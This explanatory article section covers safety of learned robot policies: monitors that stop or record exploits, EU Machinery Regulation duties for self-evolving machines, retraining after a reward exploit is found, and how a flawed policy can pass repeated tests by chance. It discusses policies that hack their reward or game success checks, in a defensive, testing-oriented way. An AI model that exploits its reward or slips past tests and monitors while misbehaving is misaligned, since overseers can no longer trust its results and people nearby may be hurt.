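### Monitoring in use

Since no set of trials covers every home or factory, some exploits will first appear after deployment. A monitor can stop the robot when a measurement crosses a limit, or record its attempts for people to review.

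Fan and colleagues' simulated data suggests that stopping the robot in time will work for some violations but not others. Contact forces that exceeded their limit typically stayed above it for one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa365, at most 200 milliseconds, with little build-up beforehand. A monitor that triggers when the force crosses the limit will usually react too late, so the robot needs limits on speed and torque that prevent the impact. Tilted and displaced objects typically stayed that way for dozens of steps. A monitor could detect a tilting cup and have the robot straighten it before much spills, if a camera can see the cup.

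Later review can catch slower changes. If more attempts finish unusually fast, or each success takes fewer grasps, the robot may have started to rely on a different strategy because an object has changed or a part has worn. People can use these signals to choose which recordings to watch, but the signals alone don't show that anything is wrong.

### What the rules require

The European Union's main law for robots sold as machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a webinar announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave that date. Machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories are exempt.

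Manufacturers have to assess risks under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of that behaviour. Unexpected strategies make this duty hard to meet, but testing helps because a hazard that has appeared in a trial is plainly foreseeable.

The control systems of such machines must keep them from acting outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. If software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they ensure a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A learned policy that only decides how to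 pick up a peg probably falls outside the assessment rule if a conventional system handles the emergency stop. No outside body would then have to examine the policy, even if it hacks its reward.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations called the term "self-evolving" unclear and asked to delay the machine-learning rules by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. In March 2026, the associations dropped the part about machine learning from a new version of their request without giving a reason.

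The rules will become stricter. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the law's text, which requires the European Commission to add these requirements through acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess risks in the meantime, even where no official standard exists, and should consider the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

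The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new edition includes material from ISO/TS 15066 on contact between robots and people. Such standards and laws are mainly meant to prevent injury, so a robot can stay within every force limit and stop on command but still put the wrong part in every box.

### Testing again after a repair

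When a test finds an exploit, the developer usually corrects the reward or the simulator and trains again. This produces a new policy, so the old trials are no longer evidence about the robot's behavior. Once the best-scoring strategy is removed, optimization favors the next best, which may be another exploit, as happened with the simulated fish and the search for carbon structures.

A developer cannot test one training run and deploy another, because runs that differ only in their random seed can differ in safety. Fan and colleagues took 1,600 attempts by the model π0.5 and made 607 pairs, each with two successful attempts from the same starting state, one within the safety limits and one outside them. They then trained the model to prefer the safe attempt. Over three training runs, the average share of test attempts within the limits rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while success fell from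 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. The best run reached 94.5 per cent within the limits, so the other two averaged about 89, though all three used the same data and method.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a flawed policy will pass by chance. If every retrained policy still uses the exploit in 5 per cent of trials, each has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 40 trials without using it. A team that retrains and retests five times then has about a 50 per cent chance that at least one policy passes, although none has improved. The team can avoid this by reserving a final set of trials, with layouts it has never used to choose or correct a policy, and running it only once, on the version it intends to deploy.

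Tests that found earlier exploits are worth keeping and running first in each new round of testing, since they take little effort and an old fault may return. After repairing the success checker, the developer can rescore old recordings to see what changed. But the estimate of how often the robot misbehaves has to come from new trials.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already in use counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures of certain kinds. A planned software update that installs a retrained policy may not qualify, even though the robot could behave quite differently afterwards.

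### The cost of rejecting a good strategy

Rejecting every strategy that looks odd would rule out real skills, such as pushing a table leg against the table for a better grip, though it would save a developer most of this work. Strict limits can also rule out real skills without anyone noticing. On one RoboCasa365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a SafeVLA-Bench limit. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the contact is unavoidable or whether all the policies could have avoided it. If it is unavoidable, enforcing the limit would mean giving up the task.

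How much evidence an odd strategy needs depends on what it gains and what it could break. Suppose a new strategy succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and the familiar one in 80 per cent, and that breaking one object cancels the value of 20 successes. The new strategy gains a tenth of a success per attempt, so it is worth using only if it dislodges that gain less than once in 200 attempts, counting only breakages beyond those the familiar strategy causes. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600 trials without any damage. That much testing is worthwhile for a factory that will repeat the task a million times, but a laboratory that needs only 50 assemblies would do better to use the familiar method.

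A developer can sometimes accept a strategy in part, for example by letting a robot drop and regrasp only the parts that passed the trials, and allowing more parts as the evidence comes in.
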